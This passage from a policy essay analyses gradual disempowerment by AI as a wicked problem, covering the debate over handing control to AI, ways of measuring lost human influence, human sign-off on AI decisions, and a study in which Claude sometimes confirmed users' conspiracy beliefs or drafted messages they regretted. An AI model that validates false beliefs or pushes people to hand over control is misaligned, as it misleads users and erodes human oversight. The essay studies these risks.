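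The forty-year delay is relevant to AI however the transition ends, since a few bad decades could last a person's whole working life. The eventual recovery is a less reliable guide, because earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do the rest. Kulveit and colleagues note that a person using a calculator still has to understand what to calculate, whereas AI systems increasingly handle that reasoning too. If AI could do almost every new task more cheaply than a person, Acemoglu and Johnson's first condition would fail, and new kinds of work wouldn't restore wages.

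For culture, Sahoo treats social media as the nearest precedent, claiming that recommendation algorithms radicalised political debate and shifted elections before anyone had governed them. The works cited for this claim are from 2014, which is too early to establish much of it. People also wrote most of the posts that those algorithms promoted, while AI can now write posts as well as rank them. The case for reviewing products before release may still be sound, but this precedent supports it only modestly.

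### How far the analogies reach

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI is the first technology that could replace human thought in every role it plays in culture, and they make similar claims about the economy and the state. If they are right, no precedent covers the last stage of gradual disempowerment, and historians won't find one with more research, because no past society had institutions that could do without people. Oman's rulers still needed soldiers, and the industrialists who overtook the landowners still needed workers.

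That is a poor reason to ignore history altogether. If AI is too different from earlier technologies for the recovery of wages after 1830 to be reassuring, it may also be too different for the neglect of people in Equatorial Guinea to be a warning. AI also has not yet replaced human thought in general. While firms and governments still need most people, the situation resembles earlier automation fairly closely, and measures that strengthened workers' bargaining power then could do so again.

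A planner can borrow a remedy more safely if she identifies why it worked and checks whether that reason still applies. Creating institutions before the money arrives passes this check today because voters and workers still have the leverage to demand them. Nobody knows whether those institutions would last once the state no longer needed people to run them.

Acting early seems to conflict with Rittel and Webber's advice not to settle on a type of solution too soon. Passing a law now that takes effect later would partly avoid the conflict. Irwin, Wu and Barez suggest phasing in a token tax only once AI profits reach transformative levels. A parliament could pass such a tax while citizens still had leverage, and revise it before anyone had to pay.

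Gradual disempowerment meets the seventh criterion on the strict reading only in its later stages, when institutions would no longer need people and the earlier remedies, which depended on that need, would stop working. In its early stages it meets the criterion only loosely. The later stages clearly differ from street crime, where a city can study what thousands of other cities have tried and expect some of it to transfer. No country has yet stopped needing its people, so there is no precedent for how they could keep their influence afterward.

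## Who judges whether a remedy is better or worse

Rittel and Webber's third criterion is that solutions to wicked problems are good or bad, not true or false. They argued that many parties are equally entitled to judge a solution, and that the parties' judgements differ with their interests, values and ideologies. No party has the power to set a rule for deciding who is correct.

Rittel and Webber added that no theory identifies the best state of a society or the best way to distribute what it produces. Air pollution had shown that individual choices don't always add up to the public good, although economists and political theorists had assumed they did. Each driver gains from driving, but everyone breathes the exhaust. Delegation to AI could go wrong in the same way. A patient, an investor and a minister might each make better decisions by relying on AI, while the whole population ended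 up with less influence than any of them would have chosen.

### Facts and values in the argument

Much of the disempowerment argument consists of factual claims. Kulveit and colleagues cite Charles Tilly, a historian of the state, who argued that governments became more inclusive largely because they relied on their citizens for taxes, labour and military service. They also point to South Korea and Taiwan, which invested in education under autocratic governments and became democracies about two generations later. The claim that states become less responsive when they need fewer taxpayers is hard to settle, but it is either true or false, and people with very different ideas of justice could agree on which.

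They would first have to agree on what "responsive" means. Oman's rulers look responsive if a researcher measures public health and unresponsive if the researcher measures political rights. The choice of measure is partly a matter of values, but once someone has chosen, whether the rulers are responsive is a factual question. Other parts of the argument also involve both a value choice and a factual question.

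| Question of fact | Question of value that remains after the answer |
|---|---|
| Do states that need fewer taxpayers do less for their citizens? | Is good government acceptable if citizens have no say in it? |
| Will income move from workers to the owners of AI? | How much should each group receive, and who should own AI? |
| Will AI systems produce most news, stories and music? | Does it matter who makes a culture if people enjoy it? |
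| Can people verify that an AI system pursues what they want? | If they can, should they let it decide for them? |

Kulveit and colleagues avoid some questions of value, such as whether present institutions are just. But they do judge relative disempowerment, and their judgement differs between systems. In the economy, they call it an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life falls, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its chosen ends. In culture, they call it "not obviously bad in and of itself" and compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures remain marginal within modern states. In this case, Kulveit and colleagues worry that people would find it harder to keep harmful ideas in check.

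Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that a state that relied on AI might have less crime, less corruption and more efficient services. Someone could accept all the paper's factual claims and still think these benefits make up for citizens' votes having less influence.

People also disagree about whose influence a remedy should protect. Rittel and Webber expected rivalries between groups to become more zero-sum as societies grew more diverse. Influence is especially likely to cause such rivalries because one group can gain a larger share of control over a decision only if others lose some, whereas economic growth can make everyone richer. A remedy that preserved today's distribution of influence would mostly protect people in rich countries. A farmer in Malawi with no say over how American companies develop AI might reasonably see little value in it.

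### Whether handing over decisions is bad

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson questions the assumption that handing decisions to AI is a loss. He describes people as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and thinks aligned AI could do much better on all three counts. He compares keeping people in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. He judges decisions by whether they are good for people, or are the ones people would have wanted, so he thinks refusing to hand control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake. He suggests that giving everyone an AI system that represents their political interests could fix many problems of oversight.

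The blogger Scott Alexander goes further, saying that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity (quoted in Teslo 2026, *Handing over humanity*). Teslo rejects this kind of "handover", arguing that people would live comfortably but no longer decide their civilisation's direction. She doesn't see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have consented to it. She also doubts that people could ever establish that the AI was benevolent.

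That last doubt supports keeping human influence as a safeguard, because people need to be able to overrule an AI system if they can't be sure it is aligned. This argument gets weaker as evidence of alignment improves, and Davidson could accept it until that evidence was strong. Teslo's appeal to self-determination doesn't depend on such evidence, because someone who believes that people ought to govern themselves, even badly, has no reason to change her mind when she learns that AI governs well. Colonies, for example, demanded independence from competent administrators as well as incompetent ones. Alignment research could therefore narrow the dispute over delegation but not end it.

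Delegation that people can revoke might satisfy many on both sides, because people could benefit from an AI system's competence without giving up control for good. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* doesn't count such delegation as permanent disempowerment. Alexander's proposal seems to go further, since an AI that chose humanity's direction could also choose whether to return control. Even people who wanted delegation to be revocable could disagree about whether a legislature, a company or each individual should be able to revoke it.

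### The public argument among AI leaders

Leaders of AI companies argued publicly about handing control to AI in November 2026. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had raised the subject in a Harvard lecture the month before. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI would take increasing control of companies and governments. He said people held this view because they thought the outcome was inevitable, not because they thought it was good, and he rejected "the forfeiture of human primacy". OpenAI published a version of the lecture, Ball's *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views were his own.

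A week later, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources were people familiar with discussions inside the company. She also listed past remarks by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" but would want to stay in charge in many other cases, even if they decided less well. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trained its AI model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

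Mills contrasted these remarks with statements from rival companies. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei replied the same day. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy and said efficiency would not justify giving up self-determination. He distinguished letting AI govern from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that he called handing over governance "a terrible idea" and said he had mixed views on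 automating tasks. He thought some deployments might need to slow or stop so that people could adapt to job losses.

He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with him about the slogans.

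Axios stood by its report, and commentators disagreed about what Amodei believes. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his post did not address his earlier remarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, calls the Axios framing uncharitable and finds the denial consistent with Amodei's public record. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks Amodei's writing and more explicit statements by other company leaders make it reasonable to infer that he supports handover.

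The executives' statements are weaker evidence of conflicting values than the headlines suggested. Amodei, Altman and Wang all publicly rejected letting AI run society, and Amodei and Altman had both called the idea "terrible". They also had commercial reasons to say so. Their companies compete, Anthropic had gone public the week before, and handover is very unpopular with the public, according to Williams. The disagreement is clearer between Alexander and Teslo, or between Ball and the Anthropic employees in Mills's report. Teslo, cited by Williams, estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover. This is one writer's estimate, but if it is even roughly right, people who know the subject well are deeply divided.

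People also disagree about where governing begins. Suppose a tax office uses AI to check returns, then to choose whom to audit, then to draft guidance, and finally to propose changes to the law. Each is a task, but together they make up much of tax policy. Amodei has said that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. One person could see such a weapon as completing a military task, and another as making a decision that only an accountable official should make. Gradual disempowerment could happen without anyone choosing to let AI govern, so everyone could oppose handover and still disagree about each step that led to it.

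### When AI changes the judges

Most of Rittel and Webber's examples assume that people's values stay much the same while they judge a remedy. Residents who object to a freeway can assess it ten years later by roughly the standards they had before. A school curriculum is closer to an exception, because it helps form the adults who will later judge it. AI could shape the values of people of every age, since they may rely on it for news, advice and company.

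Kulveit and colleagues point out that many earlier cultures would have found the modern Western idea of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible. Individual freedom, the value Teslo and Amodei appeal to, is therefore partly a product of culture and could fade as culture changes.

In Davidson's strongest case for gradual disempowerment, people adopt ideologies that excuse handing over resources to AI systems. Some say they are in no position to judge an AI system that wants to use resources for something worthless. Others claim not to care what happens in twenty years, or prefer AI systems that play down the risks. People who object lose influence because they deploy less AI and start fewer AI companies.

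Wealth can shift towards supporters of delegation even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose objectors own half of a country's wealth and earn 5 per cent a year, while everyone else earns 10 per cent. If both groups reinvest everything, the objectors' share after $t$ years is

$$\frac{1.05^t}{1.05^t + 1.10^t}.$$

It falls to about 28 per cent after 20 years and 13 per cent after 40. Markets would respond less and less to what objectors wanted, even though there were as many of them as before. Equal votes would partly protect them, provided wealth didn't buy political influence, but would not help if the objectors themselves came to approve of delegation.

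A planner would then have to decide whether to trust people's judgement before the change or after it. If she uses today's values, she may block changes that later generations would be right to welcome, much as earlier generations might have blocked votes for women. If she asks people afterwards, any change that makes people approve of it will pass. Immediate feedback may not help either, since Sharma and colleagues found that users tend to rate potentially disempowering conversations more highly.

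Davidson also gives a reason to expect some correction. People whom AI exploits would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy those who were flourishing. This could work for harms that are easy to see, such as debt or loneliness. It would work less well if the people who handed over the most to AI became the richest, because they would look successful. Kulveit and colleagues argue that researchers can still study how a culture affects human welfare, even if it also shapes what people want. Life expectancy, for example, doesn't depend on what people value. Influence is harder to assess this way, because people who no longer valued it might not count its loss as a harm.

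### Agreement about the worst outcome

Nearly everyone would call absolute disempowerment bad. Kulveit and colleagues describe a version in which AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and governments treat citizens as threats to manage. People with very different politics could oppose this. Teslo mentions a few writers who would welcome AI replacing humanity, but she doesn't think the view is common. An employee of a large AI company told her that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but was much better than everyone dying. Teslo would probably agree with that ranking, but they would differ over whether rule by a benevolent AI counts as a success.

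People who agree about the worst outcome may disagree about remedies, because remedies have drawbacks. Suppose a strict limit on AI would cut a country's output by a tenth and reduce the chance of absolute disempowerment from 5 to 4 per cent. Two people could accept both figures, dread the outcome equally and still disagree about the limit. One might oppose it because she has a cancer that AI could help to cure, while the other might support it mainly for her grandchildren's sake.

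The boundary between relative and absolute disempowerment also depends on values. Kulveit and colleagues compare people under absolute disempowerment to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. Such people would have their material needs met, so their disempowerment would be absolute only if understanding and taking part in decisions count as basic freedoms. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears a world in which people no longer understand finance, politics or science. Some people would call that a catastrophe, while others might find it as acceptable as flying in an aircraft they couldn't build.

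Gradual disempowerment meets the third criterion on both readings. The strict reading clearly fits relative disempowerment. With absolute disempowerment, people mostly agree that it should be avoided but disagree about how much to give up to avoid it. A parliament can decide which remedy becomes law, but its vote doesn't prove the remedy's opponents wrong.

All of this is also true of street crime, so the conflict of values doesn't set gradual disempowerment apart. It does differ moderately in that the people judging the remedy might themselves change. Voters who dislike a policing policy can usually vote against it at the next election, with much the same values and power as before, but voters who had handed many decisions to AI might by then have less power or no longer mind. The case for expecting so large a change in values still rests mostly on scenarios such as Davidson's.

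## Stopping rules and tests of success

A planner who has chosen a remedy needs to know when to stop and whether the remedy is working. Rittel and Webber's second criterion is that a wicked problem has no stopping rule. Their fourth is that its solutions have no immediate or ultimate test.

### Time, money and patience

A chess player can stop searching once she has found checkmate. Rittel and Webber held that a planner has no such stopping point, because she never fully understands the problem and the effects of her plan never end. A little more effort might always produce a better plan. She therefore stops for reasons outside the problem, when she runs out of money, time or patience, and declares the plan good enough.

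Patience may be the hardest of these to maintain for gradual disempowerment, because success would look like nothing happening. Nuclear deterrence has the same difficulty. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* quotes Freedman and Michaels's remark that deterrence "succeeds when nothing happens". After ten quiet years, a finance minister could conclude that a programme to protect human influence had worked, or that nobody had ever needed it. A planner might also have to stop because she no longer has the influence to continue, a reason that Rittel and Webber didn't list.

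A problem can require endless work without being wicked. A water company never finishes supplying clean water, yet Rittel and Webber counted the water supply among the relatively easy problems. The company can test a sample and know that the water is safe today. Under a strict reading, the second criterion therefore depends on whether anything could show that human influence was safe, permanently or at least for now.

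### Failure as the only ending

Some public problems end in success. Smallpox last spread naturally in 1977, and after two more years of searching for cases, an international commission certified that it was gone. Countries could then stop vaccinating, because the virus had no animal host from which it could return.

Gradual disempowerment has no equivalent of the last case. A permanent loss of influence would end the problem in failure, since people could no longer do anything about it. But if people keep their influence this year, they still have to keep it next year, when AI systems and the institutions that use them will have changed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* judges whether people have avoided the loss "under the adopted criteria", and a later generation could adopt different criteria.

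An example with invented numbers shows why success is so hard to recognise. Suppose that in one world the chance of people permanently losing their influence is 5 per cent in every decade. In a second world it is 5 per cent in the first decade and then halves every decade. People in the first world will almost certainly lose their influence eventually, while people in the second have about a 90 per cent chance of never losing it. A planner in the second world has largely succeeded, but to know that, she would have to understand why the risk was falling. Thirty years without a permanent loss would be very weak evidence about which world she is in, because the chance of that is 86 per cent in the first world and 91 per cent in the second.

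Failure would end the work, but a planner couldn't necessarily use it as a stopping rule either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that formal authority could persist after effective influence had disappeared. A parliament might go on debating AI laws for years without realising that its laws no longer mattered. (Whether any such loss would really be irreversible is a separate question.)

### Thresholds for human influence

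Governments could try to create a stopping rule by agreeing on thresholds. For example, a government might consider the courts safe as long as human judges decided nine cases in ten. Such a number is hard to set because nobody has located a tipping point beyond which human influence is critically compromised. Kulveit and colleagues make finding these points a research priority. Even for military systems alone, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* expects human control to decline so subtly that people might not notice before they had ceded authority. Until researchers find a tipping point, a threshold is partly a guess about where the danger begins and partly a decision about how much loss to accept.

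People also change their behaviour to meet a threshold. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues this about national rankings of AI readiness. A government that accepts a ranking starts to govern towards the definition of readiness behind it, even if foreigners wrote that definition. A justice ministry with a nine-in-ten target could likewise meet it by having judges sign rulings that an AI system had written. The paper recommends treating an index as open to dispute and keeping the capacity to audit it. This is sensible, but the capacity to audit official figures is part of the influence that people might be losing.

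Thresholds are more useful for deciding when to act than when to stop. A central bank with a 2 per cent inflation target knows roughly when to raise interest rates, and it keeps managing inflation after reaching the target. A threshold for human influence could similarly oblige a government to step in, without implying that the work would ever be finished.

Gradual disempowerment therefore meets the second criterion on the strict reading. That could change if someone found an arrangement under which human influence sustained itself and could explain why it would last, as scientists could explain that smallpox would not return because it had no animal host. Street crime has no successful ending either, so the two problems differ only moderately here, in whether stopping too early can be reversed. A city that cuts its police budget too early can restore it when robberies rise, but a country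 that stops protecting human influence too early may not get another chance.

### Immediate and ultimate tests

Rittel and Webber wrote that people can immediately find out how good an attempted solution to a tame problem is, and that the few people involved control the test. But a remedy for a wicked problem produces "waves of consequences" over a practically unlimited time. Later harms may outweigh the benefits, and nobody can trace the consequences through all the lives they affect.

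An immediate test would show soon after a remedy began whether it was working, while an ultimate test would settle permanently whether trying it had left people better off. No policy has an ultimate test, which is why Arrhenius and Roussos suspected that the fourth criterion applied to everything people do. Policies differ much more in how well they can be tested immediately. Within a year of changing its policing, a city can count reported burglaries and survey residents about unreported ones. Both figures have errors, but they rest on something people usually know, which is whether their home has been burgled.

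People may not know when they have lost influence, so researchers have to rely on indirect signs. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, for example. *Tracking AI Influence*, a website inspired by their argument, gathers indicators of AI's influence over the economy, culture and society. But more influence for AI doesn't always mean less for people. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that many proposed metrics can't distinguish uses of AI that empower people from those that disempower them. If AI writes all of a company's code, its programmers may have lost control of their software, or they may be building much more of what they want.

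Most of the obvious indicators have two readings of this kind.

| Finding | If people are keeping their influence | If people are losing it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP rises | Owners, shoppers and voters still decide what the economy produces | Firms run by AI mostly serve one another |
| AI produces most popular music | Musicians use it to make what they had in mind | Listeners take whatever the systems supply |
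| Laws become more complex | AI explains them, and citizens understand more than before | Only AI systems can follow them |
| Officials rarely overrule AI | The AI rarely makes a mistake | The officials have stopped checking |

The LessWrong post suggests adding evidence from interviews and people's own reports of how much control they have, and asking whether people can predict what a system will do. An artist who can realise a particular vision has more power over the result than one who writes prompts and picks from the outputs. Mathematical measures of power might also help, but they can miss whether people know how to use the power they have. Someone given a remote control for the universe, with no explanation of the buttons, could in principle bring about almost anything but wouldn't be particularly empowered.

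### Why prosperity can mislead

Governments already track growth and household income, and both could look excellent during relative disempowerment. In his 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud said the early stages would probably be very good for the average person, because almost every product and service would get cheaper or better. He imagined people enjoying luxury apartments, possibly for a long time, while the machine economy kept growing. The danger would come later, once that economy had doubled enough times to make some basic resource scarce, perhaps land or energy.

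A standard income figure might not show that change for a long time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that household income doubles every 20 years and the price of land doubles every 10. After 40 years, a household has four times its original income but can afford a quarter as much land. If other goods had become very cheap, official statistics might still show a large rise in living standards. The price of land and energy relative to ordinary incomes would be a better warning sign than income alone, though it would be a poor measure of political influence.

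Duvenaud expects a similar pattern in politics. Politicians who rely on AI advisers may do their jobs better at first, and voters may feel well served. Surveys of trust in government could improve while politicians gradually become what he describes as passthroughs for their advisers.

### The Gradual Disempowerment Index

The Gradual Disempowerment Index would bring such measurements together. Duvenaud said in August 2025 that his co-author Deger Turan and others were "trying to make" it. Turan is the chief executive of Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. The index doesn't appear to have launched. In July 2026 Metaculus listed three indexes, on the spread of AI through society, readiness for artificial general intelligence by 2030 and threats to American democracy. The website for the 2025 disempowerment paper had no index in its menu that October.

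Duvenaud expected it to be very hard to measure whether a group can advocate for its interests. Researchers have to define what it means for a group to want something, and then estimate what would have happened if it had wanted something else. Comparing laws with opinion polls wouldn't be enough, because the two would match almost perfectly if AI systems persuaded voters to like whatever the government was already doing. Cases where the public wants something that powerful institutions oppose are more informative, because researchers can see who prevails.

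Forecasts might give earlier warning than statistics about the past. Metaculus already builds indexes from forecasts, including one on American democracy that combines 40 questions. People can score forecasts of next year's wage share or court rulings once the results are known, but there is no obvious date on which anyone could settle whether humanity has permanently lost its influence.

### A study of 1.5 million conversations

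The most detailed measurements so far concern individual people. In January 2026 Sharma and colleagues published a study of 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, AI models did most of the reading. One model removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical requests, and a more capable one graded the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. In a comparison with human graders, over 95 per cent of the model's grades were within one level of the human's. This standard is fairly lenient, because a model that graded every conversation "mild" would meet it for all but the severe cases.

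The study looked for three kinds of distortion:

- **Reality distortion**, in which the assistant could give a user false beliefs or confirm ones she already has. In some conversations Claude agreed with users that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them.
- **Value judgement distortion**, in which the user hands moral judgements to the assistant, for example by accepting its verdict that her partner is "toxic".
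- **Action distortion**, in which the user hands over decisions or actions that express her values. Some users sent romantic messages exactly as Claude had written them.

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for these distortions, because a transcript rarely shows what a user truly values or what she does afterwards.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for reality distortion, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them. The other two kinds were rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some distortion, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

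Sharma and colleagues also found signs that some of this potential had turned into harm. Users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and to have acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Several regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and the study's summaries include the phrase "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message has no particular reason to go back and tell the assistant.

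Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, the researchers looked for a trend in a different sample of more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The proportion with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. A shift towards riskier topics can't fully explain the rise, since the proportion also grew within those topics.

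But the people who rate conversations, and their reasons for rating them, may have changed. Suppose that 5 of every 100 rated conversations are troubling and 40 are complaints about simple errors. If a better model eliminates those errors and the complaints stop, the troubling share rises to about 8 per cent, even though the number of troubling conversations hasn't changed. Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility and don't attribute the increase to any one cause, including the new Claude models released around that time.

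Users gave higher ratings to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, which suggests that immediate tests of success can mislead. Ratings were well below average where users had acted on Claude's judgement and showed signs of regret, but above average where users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings can therefore help detect harm that users recognise, but someone who has come to believe in an imaginary conspiracy may rate the conversation highly because it seemed helpful.

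AI developers can't easily avoid this problem by automating the ratings. They often train assistants with a preference model, which predicts the answer people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 prompts written to draw out disempowering answers. Picking the answers it favoured didn't much change how common disempowering answers were.

The study shows much less about society as a whole. It covers one company's assistant, and people who choose Claude may differ from those who choose its competitors. It also examines conversations one at a time, so it can't track a person who relies on the assistant a little more each month. Above all, it measures only individuals' beliefs, judgements and actions, so the rate of distorted conversations could fall to zero even if no one had regained a say over the government's budget.

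The study also depended on data that only Anthropic holds, and two of the four authors worked there at the time. The team published its prompts and grading rules so that other developers could repeat the work. Rittel and Webber thought the people solving a tame problem control the test. But a regulator testing a remedy for gradual disempowerment would need the cooperation of the companies she regulates.

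### When officials stop overruling the AI

A rule requiring human sign-off looks easier to test, because every overruling leaves a record. In an invented example, a benefits agency uses AI to decide 100,000 claims a year, and an official must approve each decision. Officials overrule 8 per cent of the decisions in the first year and 0.5 per cent five years later.

The agency could present this as proof that its AI has improved. If officials overrule only wrong decisions, the overruling rate is

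$$r = e \times d,$$

where $e$ is the share of the AI's decisions that are wrong and $d$ is the share of those wrong decisions that officials catch. The agency's records contain $r$ but neither $e$ nor $d$, so very different situations can produce the same 0.5 per cent.

| | First year | Later: better AI | Later: inattentive officials | Later: some of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions by the AI | 10,000 | 625 | 10,000 | 2,500 |
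| Share that officials catch | 80% | 80% | 5% | 20% |
| Decisions overruled | 8,000 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Wrong decisions approved | 2,000 | 125 | 9,500 | 2,000 |

Far fewer claimants suffer a mistake when the AI is better and officials are attentive. When officials are inattentive, nearly five times as many claimants suffer one as in the first year. In the mixed case, the AI makes a quarter as many errors as before, but officials' attention has declined just as fast, so no fewer claimants suffer a mistake.

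The agency could separate these cases by planting errors. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes sending reviewers examples they should flag and checking whether they do. If the agency mixed 200 wrong decisions into the officials' normal work, and corrected them before they affected anyone, attentive officials would catch about 160 and inattentive ones about 10. Chance would move those results by only a few percentage points, so the agency could easily tell the two groups apart. Dividing $r$ by the measured $d$ would then give an estimate of how often the AI was wrong.

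Planted errors have to resemble real ones. As an AI system improves, its obvious mistakes may disappear first, and officials who catch obvious planted errors may still miss subtle real ones. The agency should therefore have independent assessors decide a random sample of approved claims again, without seeing the AI's answer. A comment under the post adds that planted errors won't reveal institutional failures, such as managers ignoring a correctly flagged mistake because they fear liability, or responding to it too slowly.

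A low overruling rate also does not always mean that human judgement has stopped mattering, because a single overruling can matter more than thousands of corrected benefit claims. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* recounts that in September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight on clouds.

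Officials who catch 80 per cent of errors are applying the agency's rules well, but the public's influence also depends on whether people can change those rules. Parliament could test this by changing who qualifies for a benefit and checking whether the AI's decisions change accordingly. For now, making and checking such changes is a routine part of passing a law, which suggests that people still have a good deal of influence over these systems.

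### Waiting for the final result

Tests of this sort work for one rule in one agency, but a society-wide remedy, such as giving every citizen an AI delegate, would be harder to judge. Political participation might double within a year and remain high for decades. But if people gradually lost the ability to judge a policy without their delegates, the early success would have been misleading, and evaluators could never rule out that such a loss would appear later.

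Forecasting could partly replace waiting to see whether a remedy works. Duvenaud is working with Alec Radford, one of the creators of the GPT language models, and others on a model trained only on text from before a date such as 1930. Researchers could use it to predict the headlines of 1940, compare the predictions with what happened, and improve their method. They could then apply the method to a model trained on text up to 2025 to forecast 2035. If this worked, planners could compare forecasts for a world with a remedy and a world without it. But economies and armies needed people in every past decade that researchers could check, so a method that predicted 1940 well might still fail for a society that doesn't need people in these roles.

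Under the fourth criterion, solutions to a wicked problem have no immediate or ultimate test. Strictly speaking, remedies for gradual disempowerment have no ultimate test, but neither does any policy on street crime. Narrow remedies can be tested within months through planted errors and repeated audits, and better data could extend these tests to more institutions. But nobody yet has an immediate test of whether people as a whole are keeping their influence.

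On this criterion, gradual disempowerment differs greatly from street crime, where a failed policy creates more victims and most of them know it. If a policy to preserve human influence fails, incomes, user ratings and trust in government could all rise. The conversation study supports this only for user ratings, and the rest is still a prediction. The prediction is still a good reason for governments to start collecting harder evidence, such as results from tests with planted errors, while officials who can do the work without AI are available to check it.

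## Trial and error, irreversibility and responsibility

Rittel and Webber's fifth criterion is that every solution to a wicked problem is a "one-shot operation". Planners cannot learn by trial and error, so every attempt counts. Their tenth criterion is that the planner has no right to be wrong.

### Why a freeway is hard to correct

A person solving an equation can try as many approaches as she likes, and a lost chess game rarely matters to anyone but the players. Rittel and Webber contrasted these with a freeway, which a city can't build just to see how it works and then easily correct. By the time the city finds that the road works badly, it has spent the money and changed the lives of people along the route. The effects of an experimental school curriculum similarly last into its pupils' adulthood. Trying to reverse such decisions creates further wicked problems. For example, a city that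 demolishes its freeway has to decide where the traffic should go and who should get the land.

Arrhenius and Roussos rightly reply that a city can correct a badly built motorway, but the city can't give displaced families back the years they spent elsewhere. Planners can still learn from a trial that has lasting consequences. If a curriculum fails, its first pupils are harmed, but the next year's pupils can benefit from what was learned. The fifth criterion is therefore a serious obstacle only when a trial does a lot of lasting harm, when planners learn little from it, or when they won't get another attempt.

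### Irreversible remedies, costly drift and permanent loss

Rittel and Webber's criterion is about remedies that planners can't undo, such as a freeway. The disempowerment argument is mostly about drift and a permanent end state. The drift becomes harder to reverse over time, as when a ministry relies on AI for so long that it no longer has staff who can do the work. In the end state, people have no realistic way to regain their influence.

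Drift can be very hard to reverse without being permanent. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences uses railway gauges to explain how societies get locked into a technology. Every mile of track raises the cost of switching to another width, even one that is no worse. Yet American railways replaced more than twenty incompatible gauges with a single standard after the Civil War. They could do this because they still had engineers, money and a reason to cooperate.

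*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* attributes the danger to growing dependence on AI systems combined with the disappearance of practical ways to contest or replace them. Disempowerment that is hard to reverse is a warning sign, but it becomes permanent only when those options are gone.

### The cost of removing Chinese models

American companies' use of Chinese AI is a current example of reversal costs. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, adapt and run on their own machines. The committees' Republican chairs compared the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee had warned about that equipment in 2012, but some carriers, mostly small and rural, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had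 to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

The chairs warned that removing Chinese models later would likewise take years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). But the delivery company DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system and could switch models for most of its other uses almost immediately (IANS, 2026, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*). The difficulty of switching seems to depend less on how many models a company uses than on how much it has built around each one.

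A company also has to know which models it is using. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and this became public only when an independent developer identified the underlying model. The chairs proposed an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models in a product for its buyers.

The chairs were campaigning for American alternatives, so they had a reason to emphasise the downsides of waiting. But their example may understate how hard it would be to reverse disempowerment. DoorDash would be replacing one AI model with another that was ready to use. A company that wanted to return work to people would have to find people who could still do it, and if every company had automated the same work, there might be few left to hire.

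### How reversible three remedies are

Remedies for gradual disempowerment also differ in how easily a government could undo them.

| Remedy | How a government would undo it | What might remain |
|---|---|---|
| A rule requiring human oversight of important decisions | Repeal the rule | Little, apart from the cost of past delays |
| A tax on AI use | Cut the rate to zero | Firms that moved abroad, and a gap in the budget |
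| A permanent state dividend | Stop the payments | People who had planned their education, work or retirement around the money |

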